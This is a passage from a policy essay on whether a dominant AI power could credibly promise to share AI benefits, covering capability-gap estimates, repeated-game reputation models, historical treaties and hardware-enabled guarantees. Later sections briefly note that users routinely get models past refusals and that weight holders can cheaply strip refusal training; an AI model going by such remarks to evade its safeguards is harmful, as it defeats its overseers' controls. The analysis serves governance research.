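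Sharing could also stop earlier. Stafford and Trager find that a deal at a middling gap requires, among other conditions, a low enough chance that any given discovery will be transformative. They keep this chance constant throughout the race, but a real leader might come to believe that its next discovery would probably be transformative. The condition could then fail while the partner was still waiting for transfers it had counted on.

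### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its list of models ends in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated that China's best models matched the scores American models had reached six and a half months earlier. The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies try to stop Chinese developers from learning from their models.

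Other figures make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a performance gap of 2.7% between their top models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record, though the newspaper is state-run and has an interest in that conclusion. A small percentage gap can still amount to a lead of several months. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, two models released in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 152.0 and 144.6, a difference of about 5%. That difference equals about six months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

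The choice of figure could affect policy. Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state may put too much into capability and too little into safety if it overestimates its rival, and may drop out of the race if it learns it is far behind.

General scores can also hide differences between fields. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release. At hacking, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and well behind the strongest closed American models.

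For states with no leading developers of their own, the gap between open and closed models may matter more. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep using it if the leader cuts off access to its own systems. Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This short lag limits what these states would lose if the leader stopped sharing. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its promise because its partner has a chance of winning the race, and access to open models does not give these states that chance.

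### Why months do not translate into discoveries

An American lead measured in months can't be looked up directly in the table above, because the model measures the gap in discoveries and the length of its periods is arbitrary. In the worked example, the leader makes 0.4 discoveries a period. If a period is a month, a seven-month lead is worth about three discoveries, and the leader refuses to share. If a period is a quarter, the same lead is worth about one discovery, and the laggard refuses to stop.

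The lead in months is also uncertain, because developers release models at irregular intervals and a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth trends to both countries' results. Epoch's figures show how much the estimate depends on the method. The gap between open and closed models averaged eight points, which would be about seven months at 14 points a year, yet Epoch measured it as four months.

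Release dates also don't account for unreleased models. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though it offers the figure as a personal estimate. A leader deciding whether to renege would know its true lead, while its partner would have to guess.

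Two laggards equally far behind may also differ in how fast they can catch up. Stafford and Trager give both states the same chance of making a discovery, but American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP calculates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk expects that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work through distillation and other means.

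In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard gains knowledge only by doing research or by accepting the deal. A laggard that can copy the leader without a deal has less reason to give up racing in return for shared discoveries. The leader also has less to offer, because the laggard will get some of the same knowledge anyway.

A laggard that depends on copying may also be less of a threat than its position suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long agreements to restrain AI could last. In its model, a follower catches up faster if it relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader. A state that is seven months behind through its own research could therefore be more dangerous to the leader than one that is equally far behind because it copies well.

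The measurements cannot show whether the American lead is too small for a deal, too large for one, or irrelevant because the benefits of basic AI are so high that no gap would make a deal possible. They are more informative about the effect of a change in the lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its countermeasures have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such measures last, China will fall further behind, and by Stafford and Trager's reasoning the United States will have less to gain from offering it a share.

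## Reputation when the leader no longer needs its partners

A leader that has nothing to fear from a partner may still share the benefits it promised, because a state that breaks its word finds it harder to get help later. Many agreements between states hold for this reason, although no court enforces them. But a bad reputation harms the leader only to the extent that it will want help later, so this incentive weakens as the leader pulls ahead and wants less help.

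### What a breach costs a leader that needs help

Suppose two states of similar strength, a leader and a partner, trade every year. The partner delivers something first, such as chip-making machines, and then the leader pays. If the leader ever fails to pay, the partner stops delivering for good. If the leader cheats, it keeps one year's payment but loses all later deliveries.

Let r be what a year of the partner's cooperation is worth to the leader, T the yearly payment, and δ the weight the leader puts on next year relative to this one.

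1. A leader that keeps paying gains r − T in every later year. Today, those gains are worth δ(r − T)/(1 − δ).
2. A leader that cheats saves T now and gains nothing later.
3. It therefore pays only if T ≤ δ(r − T)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to T ≤ δr.

With δ at 0.9, the leader will pay up to 27 to keep cooperation worth 30 a year. If it grows so strong that the same cooperation is worth only 2, it will pay no more than 1.8.

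Suppose the leader had agreed to pay its partner 10 a year. While the partner's help is worth 30 a year, a leader that cheats saves 10 once and loses future gains worth 180. When the help is worth only 2, the leader loses 8 a year by keeping the agreement, so it benefits if the partner punishes cheating by refusing to deal with it again.

As the leader becomes more patient and δ approaches 1, the limit rises towards r but never passes it, so even a leader that cares about the distant future as much as the present will not pay more than 2 a year for help worth 2. The condition also assumes that a cheated partner responds as harshly as it can. But the partner might prefer to keep trading and ask for payment in advance. The leader would then lose less by cheating, and the most it could credibly promise to pay would be less than δr.

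### When both sides can see the end coming

A partner can lose its payments while its help is still valuable. Suppose both states know that the leader will need help for exactly five more years. In the fifth year, the leader will not pay because it has no later deliveries to lose. The partner expects this and delivers nothing that year. The leader then has no reason to pay in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal fails from the start. Payments of money to a laggard could fail in the same way in Stafford and Trager's model.

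In laboratory games, people often cooperate for some time even when they know which round is last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish and rational players can do so too, if one of them has a small doubt about the other. In each round of their game, both players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets a, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets b, which is less than 0.

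The doubt is a small probability, q, that one of the players always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. If that player is the leader, it resembles a leader that is honest by nature and shares benefits for as long as its partner helps. A selfish leader gains by imitating an honest one, because once it cheats, the partner knows it is selfish and neither side gains anything from the remaining rounds. The selfish leader therefore cooperates while many rounds remain and cheats only near the end.

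Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any cheating has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If one ignores outcomes that the players could improve on without hurting either, nobody cheats while more than this many rounds remain:

1 + (2a − 4b + 2q)/q

For example, let a be 1.5 and b be −1. The limit is 73 rounds if the partner sees a 10% chance that the leader is honest, and 703 if it sees a 1% chance. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the 10% chance sustains cooperation for at least the first 927. Cooperation may last longer, because the limit is loose. When q is 1, the formula gives ten rounds, although cheating would occur only in the last. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

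An AI race may give the two states only a few rounds, and the formula guarantees nothing for a short game. The proof also implies that a partner learns nothing from watching the leader keep its promises for years, because a selfish leader behaves exactly like an honest one until near the end. If the partner saw a 10% chance of honesty at the start, it should still see a 10% chance as the end approaches. If the leader owes a share only after its victory, that share comes due when there are no later rounds in which breaking the promise could hurt the leader.

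Cooperation also depends on what each side is unsure about. If the partner suspects only that the leader enjoys mutual cooperation, and both sides know that the partner would gain by cheating, both cheat from the first round. Cooperation can survive if each side suspects the other of enjoying it, but even then Kreps and colleagues could not rule out equilibria in which it fails.

Cooperation also collapses backwards from the last round only if both sides know which round is the last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Nobody knows when a leader in AI will stop needing foreign chip-making machines. If the leader thinks there is a 20% chance each year that its need will end, it gives the future only 80% of its previous weight, and the condition becomes T ≤ 0.8δr. Help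 worth 30 then supports a payment of up to 21.6 instead of 27. An uncertain end date therefore lowers the payment the leader can credibly promise but does not eliminate it. Once the need has ended, though, the leader knows it and can stop paying.

### Promising not to crush a rival

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI, but to a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. An adversary that did not believe the promise might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that ability.

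The "power shift" problem is that a penalty for breaking its promise to share AI benefits has to matter to the United States after its power has grown. A sum of money that would hurt it today might be trivial after an AI boom. Its present conduct, under pressure from other states, is also weak evidence of what it would do without that pressure.

The "type shift" problem is that a government's intentions may change. Governments lose elections, and leaders who never thought of dominating other countries may become interested once they can. Standard models of signalling between states leave this out by assuming that a government is permanently restrained or aggressive. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) gives an example from before 1914. After Prussia's victories over Austria and France, Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and signed a series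 of treaties to reassure the other powers. This helped to delay an alliance between France and Russia until his successors reversed his policy.

In Patell and Guest's basic model, the adversary cannot tell whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. The leader promises restraint and loses m if it breaks the promise. The adversary then either attacks or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader would gain V from trampling the adversary, so it holds back only if m is at least V.

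The adversary is safe only if the penalty m exceeds what the most aggressive leader it might face would gain by attacking, not just what an ordinary leader would gain. The penalty applies only if the leader breaks its promise, so an aggressive leader will make the same promise as a restrained one, wait for its advantage and then attack. The adversary cannot tell the two apart by what they say beforehand. Patell and Guest think ordinary damage to a reputation is far too small a penalty to stop the aggressive one.

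Spending money at the start does not show that a leader will be restrained later. An aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding an early war, so it will spend at least as much as a restrained one would. Generosity during an AI race has the same problem. Aid such as the $100 million that the United States pledged in 2024 is useful to those who receive it, but a government that planned to keep all the benefits later would also have good reason to offer it.

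A restrained leader may also turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. Let p be the probability that it does, c what the adversary would lose by fighting now, and L what the adversary would lose by being trampled. Waiting is worthwhile for the adversary only if p ≤ c/L. If it thinks being trampled would be 20 times as bad as a war today, it will wait only if p is at most 5%.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases. An adversary may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would want to use it for conquest. A modest increase in trust could then be enough to prevent a war. They also discuss making trampling physically difficult, which does not depend on reputation.

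### What carries over to a promise to share

Both difficulties apply to benefit sharing. A leader needs its partners less as its power grows, and the government that owes the share may not be the one that promised it. The same test also applies, because the penalty for withholding the share has to deter even a leader that does not care about the partner's welfare.

A leader that breaks a promise to share benefits keeps only the share it owed, while one that conquers its rivals may gain control over everything they have. A smaller penalty can therefore be enough to deter the broken promise. Unfortunately, the penalty probably will be smaller, since other states have more reason to resist a conqueror than a country that has stopped sharing.

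The partner can also tolerate more doubt than the adversary, because the leader promises it much more than it would spend. In the earlier example, a partner could spend 10 to help a leader that promised it 200, but it refused because it was certain that the leader would act selfishly. If it sees a 5% chance that the leader will be honest when the payment comes due, its expected share is 10 and it breaks even. The partner could thus accept a 95% risk of default, while the adversary in the example above could accept only a 5% risk of being trampled.

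That conclusion holds only if the partner has nothing else to lose. If its help also brings the leader closer to being able to dominate it, the partner may lose far more than 10 by helping, and it has to weigh the promises of restraint and sharing together. A leader tempted to change its mind can keep a promise of restraint by doing nothing, but sharing usually requires a government to find money or computing power every year, and it could stop at each new budget.

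### Whether states remember broken promises

So far, the argument has assumed that other states notice a breach and change their behaviour. The best-known evidence that they do comes from sovereign debt. In his history of lending to governments, the political scientist Michael Tomz argued that countries repay foreign creditors largely to protect their reputation with future lenders. Debt is close to the repeated game above because most governments expect to borrow again. A hegemon would be more like a borrower that never needed another loan, so debt is poor evidence about how it would behave.

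Jonathan Mercer doubts that good behaviour builds a useful reputation. As Cebul and colleagues summarise his view, observers often attribute a state's favourable conduct to its circumstances, so they learn little about how it will act in different ones. An AI leader's partners could reasonably make the same inference. If the leader shares benefits with them while it depends on them, they cannot tell whether it does so out of honesty or only because it needs them. Daryl Press is among the scholars who attribute the credibility of threats to a state's power rather than its record.

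Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply that past behaviour does show what a state wants and how willing it is to fight, which helps others judge whether its aims are limited. This helps a partner who is unsure of the leader's motives, but not one who fully understands the leader and can see that it will have a reason to break its promise. Cebul and colleagues concede that a reputation for restraint can reassure the second kind of partner only if the leader would lose enough by damaging that reputation.

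In a 2018 experiment on the effects of power and reputation, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan, and promised peaceful relations in return. Respondents read different versions, which varied whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

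Chinese military superiority lowered belief in China's assurance by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. The record helped about as much whether China was strong or weak. This is encouraging for a powerful state, but military superiority in one region is far from hegemony, and China in the scenario still had reasons to care what others thought.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, isolated the effect of the broken promise more cleanly. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

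| Effect of learning about the broken commitment | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average rating | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Change in share likely to believe future commitments | −18 percentage points | −5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

People seem to hold a broken promise against a country, and more so if it is a rival. But Takei found no significant fall in their willingness to work with either government. In the repeated game, the leader shares benefits because its partner would otherwise stop cooperating. If others believe the leader less but keep cooperating, it has little reason to share them. Both experiments questioned members of the public, whose reactions may differ from those of officials.

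Libya is a real case of a state giving up its leverage first. Before dismantling his early-stage nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi obtained assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow his government. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against him, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke the assurance. By then the United States had a different president, and Libya had little left to withhold.

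### Punishment by other partners

A leader that cheats one partner may lose the trust of all the others. That matters only if it still needs something from some of them. Suppose ten partners each provide help worth 2 a year, and all would stop if the leader cheated any of them. If it cheated at all, it would then cheat all ten at once, so each partner can still count on only 1.8.

A partner that remains important can protect weaker ones. Suppose a chip supplier provides help worth 30 and is promised 10, while five smaller partners each provide help worth 2 and are each promised 5. The leader receives 40 and owes 35. With δ at 0.9, it will give up to 36, so all six promises hold, although no smaller partner could have enforced its promise alone. If the supplier's help also falls to 2, the limit drops to 10.8, well below the 35 owed, and the arrangement fails.

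The supplier must also be willing to give up its own payments because the leader cheated someone else. Takei's respondents were likewise not the ones cheated, and they judged an ally's broken commitment more mildly than a rival's. American allies might excuse the United States for withholding a promised share of the benefits from China.

Patell and Guest think even a dominant United States would lose something by destroying its reputation, because it would have to rule as a tyrant instead of being admired for its prosperity. They doubt this loss is enough by itself to deter it. The loss should deter conquest more than it deters a missed payment, which few people would call tyranny.

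### Objections at home

The leader's own citizens might punish a government that broke its word, but the evidence is mixed, as Takei's review shows. Jack Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, and Kai Quek found a similar effect. Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the Levy team's experiment but could not reproduce the result.

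Those experiments concern wars, in which citizens may die because a leader broke a promise. A government that withholds a foreign partner's share has more to spend at home, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a breach that seemed to benefit them. It remains unclear whether democracies make more credible assurances than other states.

Domestic politics can also weaken trust in advance, because a partner that worries about the next government will not be reassured by the current one's good intentions. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* describes research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that polarisation among the American public undermines foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power.

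### When the leader doubts that its dominance will last

A leader that no longer needs its partners might need them again if rivals catch up or a new technology makes another country's resources essential. A cautious leader would therefore keep sharing benefits so that it still has partners if that happens.

The repeated game shows how much this is worth. Suppose the partner's help is worth 2 a year to the leader while it is dominant and 30 a year after its dominance ends. Dominance has the same probability of ending each year, and once lost it never returns. The leader owes the same payment every year, whether or not it is dominant, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

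| Yearly chance that dominance ends | Largest credible yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 4.1 |
| 5% | 10.5 |
| 10% | 15.1 |

Even a small doubt about staying dominant greatly increases how much the leader would share. With a 5% chance each year of losing its dominance, the leader would expect to keep it for about 20 years, yet would still share more than five times as much as a leader that was certain of its position. This reply supports the promise more than the other two do.

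The argument that a leader will keep its promise in case it needs its partners again depends on those partners remembering a breach decades later and refusing a deal that would then benefit them. It also assumes that the leader's chance of losing dominance is fixed, but the leader can try to reduce it. If sharing the benefits would help others catch up, withholding them lets the leader keep more for itself and makes it less likely to ever need its partners again.

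## Binding a state that no authority stands above

A leader that no longer worries about its reputation might still keep a promise if something forced it to. Inside a state, courts can provide that force. If a company refuses to pay a supplier, the supplier can sue, the court can order payment, and officials can take the money from the company's bank account. This works even if the supplier is far weaker than the company, because the state that enforces the judgment is stronger than both.

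A treaty is legally binding, but no authority above the states that sign it can force them to comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings. When Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution, and Nicaragua never received the money.

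A treaty usually gives the injured state permission to retaliate, which is worth little if that state is small. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend protection for American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year, or about $1.50 for every $1 million of American output. More than a decade later, the United States still had not settled the dispute.

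With no court to enforce the promise, a leader and its partner can try to secure it in two ways. They can arrange a punishment for breaking it, which works only while someone remains strong enough to carry it out. Or they can make the promise impossible to break, for example by having the leader hand over the promised benefits in advance. The second method doesn't need a strong enforcer later, but the leader has to agree to it before becoming dominant, because afterwards nobody can make it agree.

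### Ikenberry's case that the strong can bind themselves

In *After Victory*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2000) studied what states do with the power they gain by winning a great war. A winner can dominate the others, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or build institutions that limit everyone's power, including its own. Ikenberry calls the last option "strategic restraint" and finds that the leading states relied more on institutions after 1815, and still more after 1919 and 1945.

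The winner gives up some freedom to use its power, and in return the weaker states accept an order that suits the winner. Institutions make this exchange believable by giving weaker states a voice, through regular meetings and access to the winner's officials. They also make the order harder to leave, because armies, ministries and companies build their routines around its rules. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election can accept defeat because the winners cannot use their time in office to shut them out for good.

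His main example is the United States, which came out of the Second World War more dominant than any earlier victor. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and several alliances in Asia. Its partners wanted these ties as well. Roland (2003) writes in a review for *American Diplomacy* that the Western states hoped to bind the Americans to their economic and military security.

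Ikenberry expects a winner to be better able to build such an order when it is far ahead and when the states involved are democracies. In his account, the winner gives up short-term gains in return for rules that will still favour it later. Those rules are most valuable to a winner that expects its advantage to shrink. A leader that expects AI to keep it ahead permanently has less reason to make that exchange, so a larger lead can still make its promise less credible.

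### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, think this account reverses cause and effect. Robert Gilpin argues that the strongest state sets up rules that suit it, and that the rules change when power shifts. An institution may therefore appear to restrain the strong state only because that state has had no reason to leave.

Many realists expected NATO to weaken after the Cold War, once the Soviet threat had gone, but it did not. Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, took this as evidence that institutions bind their members. But the United States still wanted NATO in the 1990s, so the alliance's survival doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had wanted to leave. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account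 of how victors use restraint but remained sceptical of "binding institutions". Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as possible.

Cases where the strong state wanted to escape its own rules are a better test. Ikenberry considered some in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), including the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. An earlier case is closer to benefit sharing, because the United States owed its partners something they could count.

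### The closing of the gold window in 1971

Under the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. The promise was easy to keep at first because in the late 1940s the United States held about $24 billion in gold, well over half of the world's official stock and far more than foreigners could claim. By the summer of 1971 it had about $10 billion left, while foreign governments and central banks held more than $30 billion in dollars. If they had all asked for gold at once, the United States could have redeemed at most a third of those dollars.

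On 15 August 1971, President Nixon announced that the United States would stop selling gold, and he put a 10% surcharge on imports. The International Monetary Fund was supposed to oversee the international monetary system, but its managing director learned of the decision only shortly before the broadcast.

America's partners had few good responses. They could keep their dollars and accept the loss, or sell them, which would push up their own currencies and hurt their exporters. They could raise tariffs against the United States, but it was one of their most important markets and protected many of them militarily. In December, the ten leading financial powers reached a settlement in Washington. The United States dropped the surcharge and devalued the dollar to $38 an ounce, but did not resume selling gold. The others let their currencies rise. By the middle of 1973, an ounce cost more than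 $100 on the open market, almost three times the $35 at which central banks had once been able to buy it.

The institutions gave the partners a voice, as Ikenberry would expect. The partners negotiated the end of the surcharge and stayed in the IMF and their alliances with the United States, but their voice did not get them the gold. In 1978 the IMF's members changed its rules to permit the floating currencies that had followed the breach. The case favours the realists on whether an institution can make a dominant state pay.

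The gold case is weaker evidence that dominance itself causes broken promises. The United States sold gold without difficulty when it was most dominant, because doing so cost it little. It stopped after its position had worsened, when it could not have paid everyone. The case fits the earlier two-period model in that the amount due had outgrown anything the partners could do in return.

The partners that had already taken delivery of their gold did best. France exchanged large sums of dollars for gold in the 1960s and shipped much of it to Paris, where the 1971 decision could not affect it. West Germany depended on American troops for its defence, and in 1967 the head of its central bank promised in writing not to convert its dollars. Both countries had the same right to gold, but West Germany's need for protection kept it from using that right in time.

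### A dominant state that did share

The Marshall Plan is the best evidence on the other side, because it shows that a dominant state can be generous on a large scale. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, most of it as grants, and for the first part of this period it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The total equalled nearly 5% of American output in 1948, or a little over 1% a year, which is above today's United Nations aid target of 0.7%. The recipients formed an organisation to recommend how to divide the aid, so they had some of the voice that Ikenberry describes.

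But the United States had a rival to contain, and it gave most when it needed Western Europe to recover and stay on its side. It ended Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied its wartime allies, within days of Japan's surrender in August 1945, and Britain had to negotiate a loan of $3.75 billion instead. The United States was no less powerful in 1948, but it had grown more afraid of the Soviet Union, and Congress approved the Marshall Plan a few weeks after communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In 1951, during the Korean War, Congress moved the remaining aid into a programme built around military assistance.

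The Marshall Plan was an investment in what Europe would do next, whereas an AI leader would be rewarding help it had already received. Congress voted on the money each year and could have stopped it at any time. The United States shared goods and money but not its most important military technology, since a 1946 law had overridden the executive's promises of atomic cooperation. The plan shows what a dominant state may do while it still has a serious rival, which an AI leader with a decisive strategic advantage would not have.

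### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A state that has already won the AI race has little reason to bind itself, so states may have to agree on terms before there is a winner. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares such a deal to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract signed before lightning strikes the house, but not from one signed afterwards.

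In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each doubling of resources is worth the same to them, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000, so both should prefer it.

The same assumptions show how quickly the opportunity disappears as the United States becomes more likely to win.

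| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept (units) | Most it would leave for China (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

Forethought calculates that both sides would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. This result depends heavily on how much they dislike risk. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each side, and neither would gain by signing an even split.

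Uncertainty about who will win makes both sides willing to sign, but it doesn't make the winner keep its promise. An insurer pays because the homeowner can take it to court, whereas no court can compel a dominant state. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarises the paper, and pointed out that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals.

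Forethought considers several remedies. One is that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to stop fearing retaliation. Forethought's precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would remain vulnerable to each other. But the United States withdrew in 2002, about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, by giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.

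A deal could instead cover a limited period, such as 20 years, and leave the rest for later negotiation. That makes it easier to sign, but one side may be much stronger by the time of the new talks and demand more favorable terms. Both sides might also race to gain the stronger position before the talks begin.

The most ambitious remedy is for the United States and China to build the missing authority together, as a military force controlled by AI systems that would enforce the agreement against either of them. Forethought thinks joint design could make such a force much harder to capture than one under human command. The force would have to stay stronger than both powers as their own technology improved, and both would have to let it grow. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

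### Collateral and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss a way to punish a breach that doesn't depend on anyone being strong enough to impose sanctions later. The leader could place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. They suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep in a country it does not control and still use remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

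Patell and Guest consider collateral for a promise not to attack, but it could also support a promise to share. In the last row of the earlier two-period table, the leader has a surplus of 1,000 and owes its partner 200, but would lose only 5 by refusing to pay. If refusing also meant forfeiting collateral worth 195, the leader would lose 200 either way.

The collateral is safe only if the leader cannot take it back. If the leader had a 50% chance of recovering the assets by force, it would expect to lose only half their value, so the collateral would have to be worth 390. With a 90% chance, it would have to be worth 1,950, almost twice the surplus. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the assets as soon as it saw a breach, so the leader would have to strike the host at the same moment as it breached the agreement. That reply works better for an attack than for a missed payment,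 because the leader can act against the host first and stop paying afterwards.

Collateral may also become trivial to a leader that AI has made much richer. The leader could promise to add to the deposit as its economy grows, but it might break that promise too. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A state seems unlikely to give up enough of them to guarantee that it will share the gains from an AI boom.

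An automatic mechanism could impose the penalty instead of a host, for instance by cutting power to important military data centres if the leader attacked someone. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure against Iran in 2025. But the states that wrote the procedure were collectively far stronger than Iran and could carry out the sanctions. Against a dominant state, only the state's own equipment would carry out the penalty, and the state might build replacement systems without the shutoff mechanism.

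### Guarantees that take the option away

A foreclosure guarantee, in Patell and Guest's terms, is something the United States does now that makes it unable to threaten other states' survival later. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to make such a threat, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyber-attacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another state's survival, whoever gives the order. If other states were sure that the guarantee worked, they would not need to trust the American government or have the power to punish it.

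A promise to share is harder to guarantee this way because the leader has to keep delivering. The nearest equivalent would be AI systems that refuse to work for the leader unless the partner receives its share of the output. Patell and Guest do not propose this, but the difficulties they raise would still apply.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. The leader would find this even easier than an ordinary user does, because it holds the model weights, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse.

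The partner would also have to verify that the systems it can see have the promised restrictions, that nobody has since removed them, and that no powerful systems exist elsewhere. Checking for systems elsewhere could mean tracking most of the large computing facilities in the leader's territory. Even an honest leader has reason to resist such inspections, because they might reveal how to build better AI.

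A restriction may be easier to check if it is narrow. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack with one that disables itself when it enters a certain territory. Using the first correctly requires interpreting a conflict that both sides may try to misrepresent, while the second requires only the weapon's location. By the same logic, a partner could more easily verify receiving a fixed amount of computing power than receiving a fair share of the benefits.

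Even a perfect restriction on one model might not last, because the leader could use that model to help build an unrestricted successor. To prevent this, each model would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same restriction. If each generation passed it on with 95% reliability, the restriction would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. The leader could also escape the restriction through inventions, because once the model has helped to design a profitable factory or a new weapon, the leader can use the design without the model.

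Patell and Guest worry about what happens if such a guarantee works, as well as if it fails. Developers could not correct a mistake in a guarantee that nobody can remove, and the same techniques could lock in a malicious rule as easily as a good one.

### Sharing a model that the leader cannot take back

The leader could instead deliver the benefit in a form it cannot withdraw, as the United States did when it let France take gold home. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this might work for AI models. The proposal, "flexHEG" for short, would add a security processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip was doing and block computations that broke agreed rules.

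The leader would send a trained model to chips in the partner's country. The partner could run it in private but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The leader could not cancel the arrangement, because it would have no control over the chips once the model was on them. Unlike an ordinary transfer, this would give the partner access that did not depend on the leader's goodwill, and would let the leader share a model that the partner could not alter or pass on.

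The main risk for the partner is that the leader has hidden a way to turn the chips off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. This might, for example, raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Duplicate processors protect against secret attempts to break the rules, but they are less suitable for making access irrevocable, because the leader could lock the partner's chips if it could make its own processor disagree on command.

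Inspectors could test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. This gives a partner some protection against a leader that wants to disable its data centres, because the leader would have to tamper with many chips. It gives the leader much less protection against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a model, and inspectors sampling at the same rate would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

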